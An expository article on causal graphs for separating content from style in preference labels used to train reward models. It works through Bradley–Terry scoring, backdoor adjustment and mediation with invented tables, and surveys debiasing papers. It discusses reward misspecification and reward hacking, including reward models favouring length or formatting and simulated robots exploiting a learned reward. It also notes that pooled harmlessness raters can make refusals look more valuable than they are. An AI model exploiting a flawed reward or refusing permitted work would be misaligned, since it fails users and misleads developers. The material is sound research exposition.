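# Causal graphs for separating content from style in preference labels

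## Preference labels, reward models and how to read a causal graph

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Companies that build language models collect these labels in bulk and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One difficulty is that raters react to an answer's content (whether it is correct and addresses the prompt) and its style (length, formatting, tone) together, and the label records only which answer they preferred. Causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, let researchers write down how content and style might each have affected that preference, and work out when the data can separate the two effects.

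Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain. One answer is a single sentence saying that it boils at a lower temperature because the air pressure is lower, so pasta takes longer to cook. The other wrongly claims that water boils at a higher temperature there, but it has a heading, three bullet points with the key words in bold and a friendly closing line. A rater who knows some physics will pick the first answer, but a rater in a hurry may pick the second.

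### Collecting the labels

An entry in a preference dataset usually holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Some datasets contain rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques instead, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. The raters may be hired annotators, domain experts, another language model or an automatic checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the choice of rater determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. For example, a program that checks only the final figure in a sum ignores bullet points, while a tired person might give credit for them. Often the raters are the users themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes datasets collected opportunistically, in which the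 same people write the prompts and judge the answers.

These labels are judgments that annotators make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer, which is the risk with the polished answer about the mountain. Pooling many raters does not remove such tastes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a single score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined the judgments, and there is no neutral "human preference" for the score to recover.

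### From labels to scores

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a preference:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

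In a reward model the score comes from a neural network that reads the prompt and the answer and outputs one number at the end of the text. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two points, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the recorded order. This is logistic regression on differences in score.

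Suppose 100 raters compare the two mountain answers and 70 choose the polished, wrong one. The loss formula doesn't include the raters' reasons. The loss over those 100 labels is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing the wrong answer is also 0.7, which means that answer leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general effect of training as moving the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data.

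Only differences between scores are meaningful here. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both answers' scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A score of 3.1 is therefore neither good nor bad until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

A policy is the language model that developers train or select to produce high-scoring answers. They usually do this by maximising the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Any property that raises an answer's score, whether correctness or a bold heading, becomes more common in the policy's answers.

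### Chains, common causes and common effects

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no direct effect. Below, C stands for the content of an answer, S for its style, and L for the label, with L = 1 when the rater prefers that answer to the alternative.

Every path through such a graph is built from three patterns. In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. For example, a correct answer to a hard question may need more steps, which make it longer, and raters may like length (C → S → L). The variables at the two ends of a chain are therefore associated. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means looking only at cases where it has the same value, blocks this association. Among answers of equal length, correctness can no longer affect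 the label through length.

A common cause works differently, but conditioning on it has the same result. If a strong and a weak language model wrote the answers in a dataset, and the strong one tends to be right and to format well, correctness and polish will be correlated even if neither influences the other. The correlation disappears among answers from either model alone.

A common effect works the opposite way. Content and style both point into the label (C → L ← S), and this path carries no association between them unless we condition on the label. For example, suppose answers fall into four equal groups: right and polished, right and plain, wrong and polished, and wrong and plain. Correctness and polish are then independent. If raters prefer any answer that is right, polished or both, every wrong answer among the preferred ones is polished, while only half of the right ones are. A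 researcher who kept only the preferred answers would find an association between polish and error that the selection alone created.

The general rule for combining these patterns is d-separation (d for "directional"). A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in Z. Z also blocks a path that contains a common effect, as long as neither that effect nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that the graph can represent.

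Inferring a missing connection in the graph from an independence in the data takes a further assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make that assumption explicitly in *RRM*, a paper on training reward models to ignore artifacts such as length. Even with it, the data seldom identify a single graph, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* stresses that observed relationships are typically compatible with many. For example, a correlation between correctness and polish fits an arrow from C to S, an arrow from S to C, or a common cause of both. Published graphs of preference labels also differ in where they place style. The arrows therefore come from knowledge of how people wrote and rated the answers.

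### Observing a value and setting it

Asking how content affects a rating means asking about an intervention. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use notation that distinguishes intervening from conditioning. P(L | C = correct) is the preference rate among answers that are already correct. P(L | do(C = correct)) is the rate after making every answer correct, for example by having an editor fix the errors and change nothing else. Intervening on C deletes every arrow into C from the graph, because the editor now sets its value instead of its usual causes.

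The two quantities differ when there is a backdoor path, a route from C to L that begins with an arrow into C. With the strong and weak models, the path is C ← writer → S → L. Correct answers come more often from the strong model, whose answers are also more often polished, and raters like polish. Correct answers therefore succeed partly because of their polish.

The backdoor criterion states which variables can repair this. A set Z satisfies it for C and L if

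- no variable in Z is a descendant of C, that is, lies downstream of it, and
- Z blocks every path between C and L that contains an arrow into C.

In this graph S meets both conditions, so an analyst can block the path with style even if nobody recorded which model wrote what. The adjustment formula then gives the effect of the intervention from ordinary data:

P(L | do(C = c)) = Σₛ P(L | c, s) P(s).

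The formula averages the preference rates for content c at each value s of style, weighting each rate by that style's share of the whole dataset. An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes.

| Answer | Comparisons | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 400 | 80% |
| Correct, plain | 100 | 60% |
| Wrong, polished | 100 | 60% |
| Wrong, plain | 400 | 40% |

When polished and plain answers are pooled, correct answers win 76% of the time and wrong ones 44%, a gap of 32 points. But four fifths of the correct answers are polished, compared with one fifth of the wrong ones. Half of all the answers are polished, so the formula weights the polished and plain rows equally, which gives win rates of 70% for correct answers and 50% for wrong ones. Correctness therefore raises the win rate by 20 points, and the other 12 points of the gap come from the backdoor path.

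Setting the content by intervention differs from a plain comparison only in how each style is weighted. A plain comparison weights each style by P(s | c), its share among answers with that content. An editor who sets the content does not change how many answers are polished, so the right weight is P(s), the style's share among all answers. The editor also does not change how raters respond to a given combination of content and style, so P(L | c, s) carries over from the data unchanged.

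Adjustment can reverse a conclusion. In a standard example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, patients who took a drug recovered less often than those who did not (about 78% against 83%), although the drug helped both men and women. This happened because women recovered less often in general and took the drug more often. After adjustment for sex, the recovery rates are 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

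All of this depends on finding every backdoor path, and some run through the rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and also like such answers. Expertise then affects both the text and the label. Adjusting for expertise closes that path, but adjusting for polish does not. The formula also needs overlap, meaning that every combination of content and style occurs in the data. If the data had no wrong but polished answers, the third row of the table would be empty and there would be nothing to average.

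### Total and controlled direct effects

The backdoor criterion excludes descendants of C because adjusting for them can remove part of C's effect. In the earlier chain, a correct answer is longer because it has more to explain. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable through which content produces part of its effect, and adjusting for it removes that part. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. One variable affects an outcome directly with strength 0.35, and also through a mediator, with strength 0.2 on the first arrow and 0.65 on the second. The indirect route contributes 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, so the total effect is 0.48. An analyst who controls for the mediator gets only the direct effect, 0.35.

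Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. The total effect of content is the change in the preference rate when someone sets the content and lets style follow as it normally would. The controlled direct effect is the change when someone sets the content and also holds style at a chosen value s:

P(L = 1 | do(C = correct), do(S = s)) − P(L = 1 | do(C = wrong), do(S = s)).

In the invented table, the two effects are both 20 points because content has no effect on style and adds the same amount at either level of polish. In general, the direct effect can vary with s. Correctness might matter a lot when both answers are plain but little when both are highly polished, so a single figure for the direct effect can mislead.

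The definition has two do's because conditioning on the mediator can bias the estimate. Suppose a question's topic affects both how long the answers are (S) and how generously people rate them (L). Length is then a common effect of content and topic, so comparing answers of equal length opens the path C → S ← topic → L. The analyst must also adjust for topic.

Which effect to estimate depends on the decision being made. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Someone deciding whether to give the drug to a population with its present aspirin habits needs the total effect. To decide whether to encourage aspirin during treatment, they need the drug's direct effect, both with aspirin and without. Designers of reward models must make a similar decision about the extra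 length that a full explanation requires.

### What "spurious" means here

If raters choose an answer because it is well laid out, style causes the label, and the graph has an arrow from S to L. Researchers often call the link between style and preference labels a spurious correlation, but in statistics that term means a correlation without causation, arising by chance or from a common cause. The term does fit the part of the association between content and label that runs through a backdoor path.

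Machine learning uses the word "spurious" more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Whether a correlation is causal does not determine whether it is useful. In one of the paper's examples, night-time brightness and tidal range both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, yet brightness predicts the tide fairly well.

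For preference labels, a property is spurious when it predicts the label but the designer does not want it rewarded. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are longer than their rivals, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text. Whether to reward a property depends on the designer's goal, so two designers could agree on every number in a dataset and still disagree about whether to remove the effect of tone. A gentle tone may be part of what a frightened patient needs from a medical answer. Similarly, numbered steps may be decoration in an answer about boiling points but a real help in a recipe.

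## Where style sits in the graph

Analysts have to decide where style belongs in the graph before they can adjust for it. Some researchers draw style as a cause of the text, some as a source of bias in the rater, and others as a by-product of good content. This choice determines whether adjusting for style removes a bias or part of the effect of content.

People use "the style path" for three separate things:

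- A common cause makes content and style occur together (C ← U → S). U might be the model that wrote the answer.
- Raters respond to style itself (S → L).
- Content produces style, which then affects the rater (C → S → L). Here style is a mediator.

The arrow from style to label is part of both the mediated path and the backdoor path C ← U → S → L, so it helps to ask separately why content and style go together and whether raters react to style. If raters ignored style, it could not distort an estimate of content's effect, whatever the reason they go together. Style would still be correlated with the label, but only because it accompanies content.

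### Common causes of content and style

The simplest published graph with a backdoor path comes from Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. They study mathematical reasoning, where one language model proposes the steps of a solution and a second, called a process reward model, scores each step. In one of their examples, the process reward model gave 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which no number can satisfy. Their graph has three arrows:

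- reasoning → score, because correct reasoning should earn a higher score;
- style → reasoning, because stock phrases, step length and similar habits influence how the model writes its steps;
- style → score, because human annotators or automatic labelling tools tend to give higher marks to steps with these features, whether or not the logic is right.

Style is itself the common cause here, so the backdoor path is reasoning ← style → score, and adjusting for style blocks it.

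Whether the arrow from style to reasoning makes sense depends on what the two terms mean. If "reasoning" means the full text of the steps, style is part of it, and the same text can't occur in two styles. Overlap then fails completely, because the adjustment formula requires the average score of that exact text in a style it doesn't have. The graph makes more sense if "reasoning" means the logic of the steps, which a writer could express in several styles. It also works if "style" means a habit the writer had before producing the text. Song and colleagues define the reasoning variable as the sequence of steps but also describe it as logically correct reasoning, so it is unclear which meaning they intend.

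In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) base a training method called Crome on a causal graph. The graph divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. Only the question and the causal attributes have arrows into the true reward. Spurious attributes can be correlated with the question or the causal attributes through unnamed common causes. The graph implies that the true reward is independent of every spurious attribute once the question and the causal attributes are fixed. The researchers also assume that the spurious attributes are unknown and far more numerous than the causal ones, so an analyst could not adjust for them one at a time.

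Srivastava and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attribute by their stability. They assume that if another team repeated the process with a different answer-writing model or different labellers, the link from causal attributes to the reward would stay the same, while correlations involving spurious attributes might change. This distinction works well for a correlation that comes from one particular writer. But if nearly all labellers like long answers, that preference would survive a change of labellers and look as stable as a preference for correct answers. The graph excludes length as a cause by giving it no arrow into the true reward. The labels in a dataset, however, record labellers' choices, which may not follow the true reward.

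A common cause can make style look important even when raters ignore it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of answers, while preference depends on quality alone. The reward model observes length exactly but quality only through a noisy measurement. It learns to reward length because a long answer is a sign of engagement, and so of quality that the noisy measurement missed. A positive weight on length is therefore weak evidence that raters like length, unless the analyst has measured content well.

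### Raters who react to style

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph containing the prompt-answer pair, the true reward, the label and a spurious factor such as length. Ideally, the label would depend only on the true reward. A direct arrow from the spurious factor to the label represents biased human judgment, for example when annotators favour answers that flatter them. A footnote defines "true" as what the user believes to be true, so the arrow marks a bias relative to the user's standard.

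The graph also splits the prompt and answer into parts by whether the spurious factor influences them. A reward model unaffected by length can use only the part that length does not influence. Wang and colleagues conclude that its scores must then be statistically independent of length. This follows only if nothing else connects length to that part of the answer. Suppose stronger models write answers that are both longer and more often correct. Changing an answer's length would not change whether it is correct, but a score based only on correctness would still be higher, on average, for longer answers.

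A style arrow means something different when it ends at the reward model's prediction instead of the human label. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw such a graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The prompt and answer contain causal and non-causal factors, and both have arrows into the predicted reward, but the non-causal factors don't influence the true reward. The unwanted arrow from the non-causal factors to the predicted reward therefore describes the trained model's behavior, and it could exist even if no rater cared about style, as in the simulation with user engagement. Developers could remove it by training the model differently, but removing the arrow from style to the human label would require changing how people rate.

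Data on human raters show why the arrow from style to label is hard to isolate. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, after accounting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and its position. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. Because the analysis accounts for the model, differences between stronger and weaker models cannot explain these associations. But the same model can give more complete answers at some times than at others, and the more complete answers are usually longer. The 5.56 points could therefore include the effect of better content.

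Researchers sometimes test a reward model by planting a style in a dataset, which reverses the arrow between style and label. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to preferred answers with a probability of 10%. The label determined which answers could get the phrase (L → S), so no rater had reacted to it. Such a test can show whether a reward model picks up a planted correlation, but not how raters respond to style.

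### Style as a result of content

Length can also be a mediator, as in the earlier chain from a correct answer to a longer one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers which are both complete and succinct are rare. Srivastava and colleagues do not draw an arrow from causal to spurious attributes, but their ideal rewrite allows for one. This rewrite changes a single causal attribute, such as clarity, and includes any effects this has on the answer's other features. They mention that length may change along with clarity.

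Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, draw length explicitly as a mediator. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an automatic judge, a version of GPT-4, prefers their answers to a baseline model's. In Dubois and colleagues' graph, the identity of the model that wrote the answer affects the judge's preference both directly and through length. The direct effect reflects the quality of the answers, while length is what they call an undesirable mediator. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, which is a question about a controlled direct effect.

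Their abstract also calls the preference for longer outputs a confounder, meaning a source of a backdoor path. That term doesn't fit their graph, because the length of an answer cannot influence which model wrote it. It makes more sense if the cause of interest is content, since content ← model → length → preference is a backdoor path. In the same graph, length is a mediator for an analyst comparing models but lies on a backdoor path for one estimating the effect of content, so the analyst has to name the cause before deciding what role style plays.

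Length may also matter mainly because longer answers carry more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. They asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and the judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. They then pasted the same text three times to make answers longer without adding information. These answers won less than 50% of comparisons, where 50% is the rate for unaltered answers.

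This suggests that the information in long answers influenced the judge more than their length did. In the graph, information would have one arrow into length and another into the label, while the arrow from length to the label would be weak or absent. But the test with repeated text is not conclusive, because pasting an answer three times also makes it less coherent, and the judge may have marked it down for that. Human raters may also differ from GPT-4. In an example from Hu and colleagues, people preferred a concise answer where GPT-4 chose a verbose one.

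If length reflects useful information, suppressing it makes preference predictions less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes results by Bu and colleagues on two ways of reducing the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. One would expect this if some of the link came from content that takes space to express.

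### One set of labels, two graphs

An invented example shows how much depends on the direction of the arrows. Take pairs of answers in which one answer has the better content and one has the more polished style. C is +1 if answer 1 has the better content and −1 if answer 2 does. S records in the same way which answer is more polished. Both values of each variable are equally frequent, and C and S agree in 80% of pairs. Raters respond to both, and the log-odds of choosing answer 1 are

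1.0·C + 0.5·S.

The sigmoid function turns these log-odds into probabilities. For 1,000 pairs this gives:

| Better content | More polished | Pairs | Raters choose answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Answer 1 | 400 | 81.8% |
| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | 100 | 62.2% |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | 100 | 37.8% |
| Answer 2 | Answer 2 | 400 | 18.2% |

When answer 1 has the better content, it is also the more polished one in four cases out of five. The observed preference rate is therefore

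P(L = 1 | C = +1) = 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.622 = 0.779.

Adjusting for style gives both styles equal weight, because answer 1 is the more polished one in half of all pairs:

0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.720.

Which of these numbers is the effect of content depends on how the answers were produced. Suppose each pair contains one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, in random order. The strong model's answer has better content in 88.7% of pairs and, independently, more polish in 88.7% of pairs. Content and style then agree when the strong model wins on both or loses on both, which happens in 0.887² + 0.113² = 80% of pairs. Content does not influence style here, so if an editor gave answer 1 the better content in every pair, it would still be more polished only half the time, and raters would choose it 72.0% of the time. The effect of content is therefore 0.720, and the rest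 of the observed 0.779 comes from the backdoor path through the writer.

Suppose instead that content produces style. The better answer has more steps to set out, so its writer adds headings and lists, making it the more polished answer in 80% of pairs. If an editor gave answer 1 the better content and let the layout follow as usual, answer 1 would be more polished in 80% of pairs, and raters would choose it 77.9% of the time. The correct figure for the total effect is therefore 0.779.

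The two accounts give different estimates of content's effect. Moving the better content from answer 2 to answer 1 raises the chance that raters choose answer 1 by 44 percentage points if content and style share a common cause, and by about 56 points if content produces style. In the second case, 44 points is still the controlled direct effect of content. It is the same whichever answer is more polished, because 81.8% − 37.8% and 62.2% − 18.2% are both 44 points.

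Both accounts produce exactly the table above, so collecting more labels of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but would not show which account is right. Both could also be partly right. If better content made an answer the more polished one in 65% of pairs, and a common cause explained the rest of the association, the preference rate after the editor's change would be 0.749.

Experimenters could tell the accounts apart by improving the content of an answer, leaving its author free to choose the layout, and recording how often that answer became the more polished one. The share would stay at 50% if the common cause produced the association between content and polish, but would rise to 80% if content alone produced it.

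### What the rater wants

The example assumes that the same kind of rater judges every pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drop this assumption by adding a variable for the rater's own context, such as their aims or the medical expertise in the earlier example. It has one arrow into the prompt, because users write their own prompts, and another into the reward that the user privately gives each answer. The prompt influences the answers. The content of an answer is therefore connected to the label by a further backdoor path:

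content ← prompt ← rater's aims → reward → label.

Another of their examples has two groups of labellers. The first group assesses how helpful a model is and writes ordinary requests. The second assesses how harmless it is and writes prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. The second group will probably see more refusals and is also more likely to approve of them. If an analyst pools the two groups, refusing will look more valuable than it is to people who simply want help.

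Comparing answers to the same prompt blocks this path, but the result then applies only to the kind of people who write that prompt. A developer cannot learn from it what the helpfulness group would think of answers to the harmlessness group's prompts. Data for such comparisons is also scarce, because often at most one user scores a given prompt and answer.

If researchers assigned prompts to raters at random, they would delete the arrow from aims to prompt and remove the confounding. The arrow from aims to reward would remain, so the two groups could still disagree about the same answer, and an average over both might suit neither.

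This graph divides the features that affect the reward into those that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic, and those that involve the answer. Style has no separate node. Length and tone belong to the second group, as does correctness, and any of them may affect what a rater wants. In the graph, the prompt can also link content with style. For instance, professional topics tend to produce formal answers, so a dataset may contain few informal answers about work.

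### Signal and artifact

Liu and colleagues instead separate features by whether they depend on the prompt. In their graph, the prompt and both answers have arrows into a contextual signal, which reflects how much better one answer meets the prompt's needs. Only the two answers have arrows into a context-free artifact, which covers features such as length, bold type and stock phrases. The signal has an arrow into the label. The graph has two versions, which differ only in whether the artifact also has an arrow into the label.

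The version without that arrow describes the reward model Liu and colleagues want to train. In this version, the artifact gives no further information about the label once the signal is fixed. Real raters may well like bold type, so this version may describe the original labels poorly, but it can still be a reasonable goal. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary training data is not always enough to distinguish the two versions, and they add new training pairs to enforce the one without the arrow.

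Neither version of the graph has an arrow between signal and artifact. The two are associated because the text of the answer pair is their common cause. The graph therefore cannot represent mediation, as when an answer is long because it is complete.

The definition of an artifact is attractive because nobody has to list every undesirable feature in advance. A developer needs only to ask whether a reader could judge the feature without seeing the prompt. The answers do not always match what a designer would want to reward, however:

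| Feature | Depends on the prompt? | Class | Would a designer usually reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | No | Artifact | No |
| Using one sentence because the user asked for one | Yes | Signal | Yes |
| Clear, grammatical writing | No | Artifact | Yes |
| Leaving out dangerous instructions | No | Artifact | Yes |
| Agreeing with a mistake in the user's question | Yes | Signal | No |

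The definition gives the desired result for the first two features. It sensibly treats the number of words as an artifact but following an instruction to be brief as part of the signal. It works less well for clear writing and safety because they are usually good whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for safety in an appendix. Their method sometimes pairs a prompt with two answers written for other prompts and labels the result a tie. If one of those answers is safe and the other unsafe, the reward model learns to treat them as equally good.

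Factual correctness is also a problem. A reader can check the claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without knowing what the user asked, and needs the prompt only to decide whether the claim is relevant. Liu and colleagues themselves list factuality, safety and style among the qualities that prompt-independent rules could cover. When they trained a smaller reward model with their method, its accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 72.3% to 70.1%, which they suspect is partly because reasoning is context-free.

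Flattery is misclassified in the opposite direction. A reader has to see what the user said to recognise that an answer agrees with the user's mistake, so such agreement counts as contextual signal, even though Wang and colleagues treat it as one of the main biases to remove.

Length is difficult to classify as content or style because its value changes with the prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the number of rating points associated with an extra standard deviation of response length rose by 1.38 for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 higher in conversations about controversial topics. Similarly, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best level of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists length alongside factual accuracy, coherence and politeness, without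 dividing them into content and style, and lets the weight of each depend on the prompt and the answers being compared.

One could keep the division into signal and artifact by counting "the right length for this prompt" as signal and any remaining preference for length as artifact. An analyst would then need to know the right length for each prompt, which a word count does not supply. For safety, Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the added training pairs with a separate safety model or written rules. The designer would have to choose those rules, because the graph puts clear writing and needless bold type in the same node.

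## What a reward model learns from labels that mix the two

A reward model can come to favour polished answers for two reasons. Raters may favour them, in which case the model has learned the raters' taste correctly. Or raters may ignore polish while the model uses it as a clue to content, which is harder to assess. Researchers often call both cases spurious correlation, but more labels or a better model can help only in the second case.

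### Raters who like polish

In the earlier invented example, where the better answer is also the more polished one in 80% of pairs, the raters' log-odds are 1.0·C + 0.5·S. Suppose a reward model measures both variables without error and fits a weight to each. With enough labels, it learns weights of 1.0 for content and 0.5 for style, because those weights make the recorded choices most probable. If two answers are equally good, it gives the more polished one a 62% chance of winning, as the raters would.

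More labels of the same kind only make these estimates more precise. The estimated style weight will usually fall between 0.33 and 0.67 with 1,000 labels, and between 0.48 and 0.52 with 100,000. It settles near 0.5 rather than zero because 0.5 is the weight the raters themselves give to style. A larger network would not bring it closer to zero either, since this one already predicts the raters' choices as well as any model can.

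The reward model has accurately learned the raters' taste, including the preference for style that the designer objects to. Testing the model on held-out labels doesn't reveal this problem, because the same raters produced them. A model that ignored style would fit those labels worse.

### Raters who ignore polish

Now suppose the raters judge content alone, so the log-odds are 1.0·C. The answer with the better content wins 73.1% of the time. The more polished answer also wins more than half the time, although no rater cares about polish. In 80% of pairs it has the better content and wins 73.1% of the time. In the other 20% it has the worse content and wins 26.9% of the time:

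0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639.

A model that used style alone would therefore predict 63.9% of the labels correctly, compared with 73.1% for a model that used content. The style model would give the polished answer a lead of ln(0.639/0.361), or 0.57 points. This is more than the 0.5 points in the example where raters did like polish, so the size of the weight does not show whether raters like polish.

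A model that reads content perfectly has no use for style here. Among pairs with the same content, polish carries no further information about the label, and with enough labels its weight falls to zero. But content is often hard to read. Counting bullet points is easy, while checking a proof is not. Suppose the model correctly identifies the answer with the better content in only some pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to style. Bayes' rule then gives the weights that fit the labels best:

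| Model identifies the better content in | Weight on its reading of content | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs (guessing) | 0 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

When the model's reading of content is 75% accurate, the model gives style more weight, because polish identifies the answer with better content 80% of the time. If the two disagree, the model scores the more polished answer higher. The earlier simulation with user engagement worked the same way. More labels do not change any row of this table. They help only if they teach the model to read content better, which moves it to a lower row.

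A reward model can also put weight on style partway through training. When both weights start at zero, the first update to each is proportional to the average difference between winners and losers. That difference is 0.46 for content and 0.28 for style, so style's first update is about 60% as large as content's. With perfect reading, later updates bring the style weight back to zero, but a developer who stops training early will keep some of it.

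*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It describes two properties of a dataset that encourage reliance on style. The first is a mean bias, where winning responses have more of some stylistic feature on average than losing ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that a model learns this difference from the first update. The second is leakage, where differences in style correlate with differences in content and so help to predict the winner.

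Moya and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a model can keep relying on such features even with unlimited data, because both properties belong to the distribution the data come from. The two properties do not guarantee this, however, since the invented example has both and a model that measures content exactly still ends with a style weight of zero. For the weight to last, something else must be wrong, such as an imperfect measure of content or a formula that does not match how raters choose.

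Real datasets contain many clues of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for them in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Markdown headers were a leading predictor of the label in the section on factual accuracy, as were teacher-like openings in the mathematics section. In another section, length and formatting mostly predicted rejection. Apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision in the safety section, although refusing a dangerous request is arguably content rather than style.

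Reward models also respond to how typical an answer is of a particular language model's writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found weak but statistically significant correlations between this typicality and reward model scores, which accounted for about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average and 4–16% for some individual models. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since a language model with a recognisable style may also write better answers.

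### Robots that learned the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem earlier in simulated control tasks. A program compared pairs of robot movements using a known reward, so the preferences depended on nothing else. The researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained one robot to maximise the model's score and, for comparison, another to maximise the true reward.

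| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the training data for the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward. The reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs.

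Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its error involved a relevant one. Nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth means the spoon is closer. The reward model learned to rely on the signed distance, so it gave even higher scores to moving the spoon behind the patient's head, where that distance is negative. The data contained too few such movements to correct the error.

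In another experiment, the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, and the robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The model had put more weight on a joint angle and on parts of the arm's action that had no bearing on the true reward, much as the model in the table of weights put weight on polish. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted view, so the missing information interfered with learning the reward rather than with doing the task.

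Test accuracy was a poor guide to how the robots behaved. Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences made behaviour much worse while accuracy stayed high. One group of reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. The failures also depended on optimization, which drove the robots into situations that were rare in the reward model's training data.

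### When content and style always agree

In all the invented examples so far, content and style favour different answers in 20% of pairs. Without such pairs, fitting cannot separate the effects of content and style. Liu and colleagues use a case with no such pairs to prove their Proposition 3.1, the earlier result that we cannot always tell from ordinary training data whether their graph has an arrow from artifact to label.

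The proof considers a signal G and an artifact A that are perfectly correlated. Suppose the artifact has no effect, so that the log-odds of preferring answer 1 are

b·G + k.

Perfect correlation means that A = m·G + h, where m and h are constants and m is positive. Adding A and subtracting m·G + h therefore changes nothing, and the log-odds also equal

(b − m)·G + A + (k − h).

For example, with b = 1 and m = 0.5, one model gives the signal a weight of 1 and the artifact a weight of 0, while another gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. Both models assign the same probability to every choice in the data, so they fit the labels equally well, however many there are. Their predictions differ only on pairs where the difference in the artifact is not half the difference in the signal, and the data contain no such pairs.

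The proposition is modest because it requires only one case in which the graphs are indistinguishable. That case also conflicts with the paper's own faithfulness assumption. If the artifact is an exact function of the signal, fixing the signal also fixes the artifact, so the artifact has no remaining association with the label, even in the graph where an arrow joins them.

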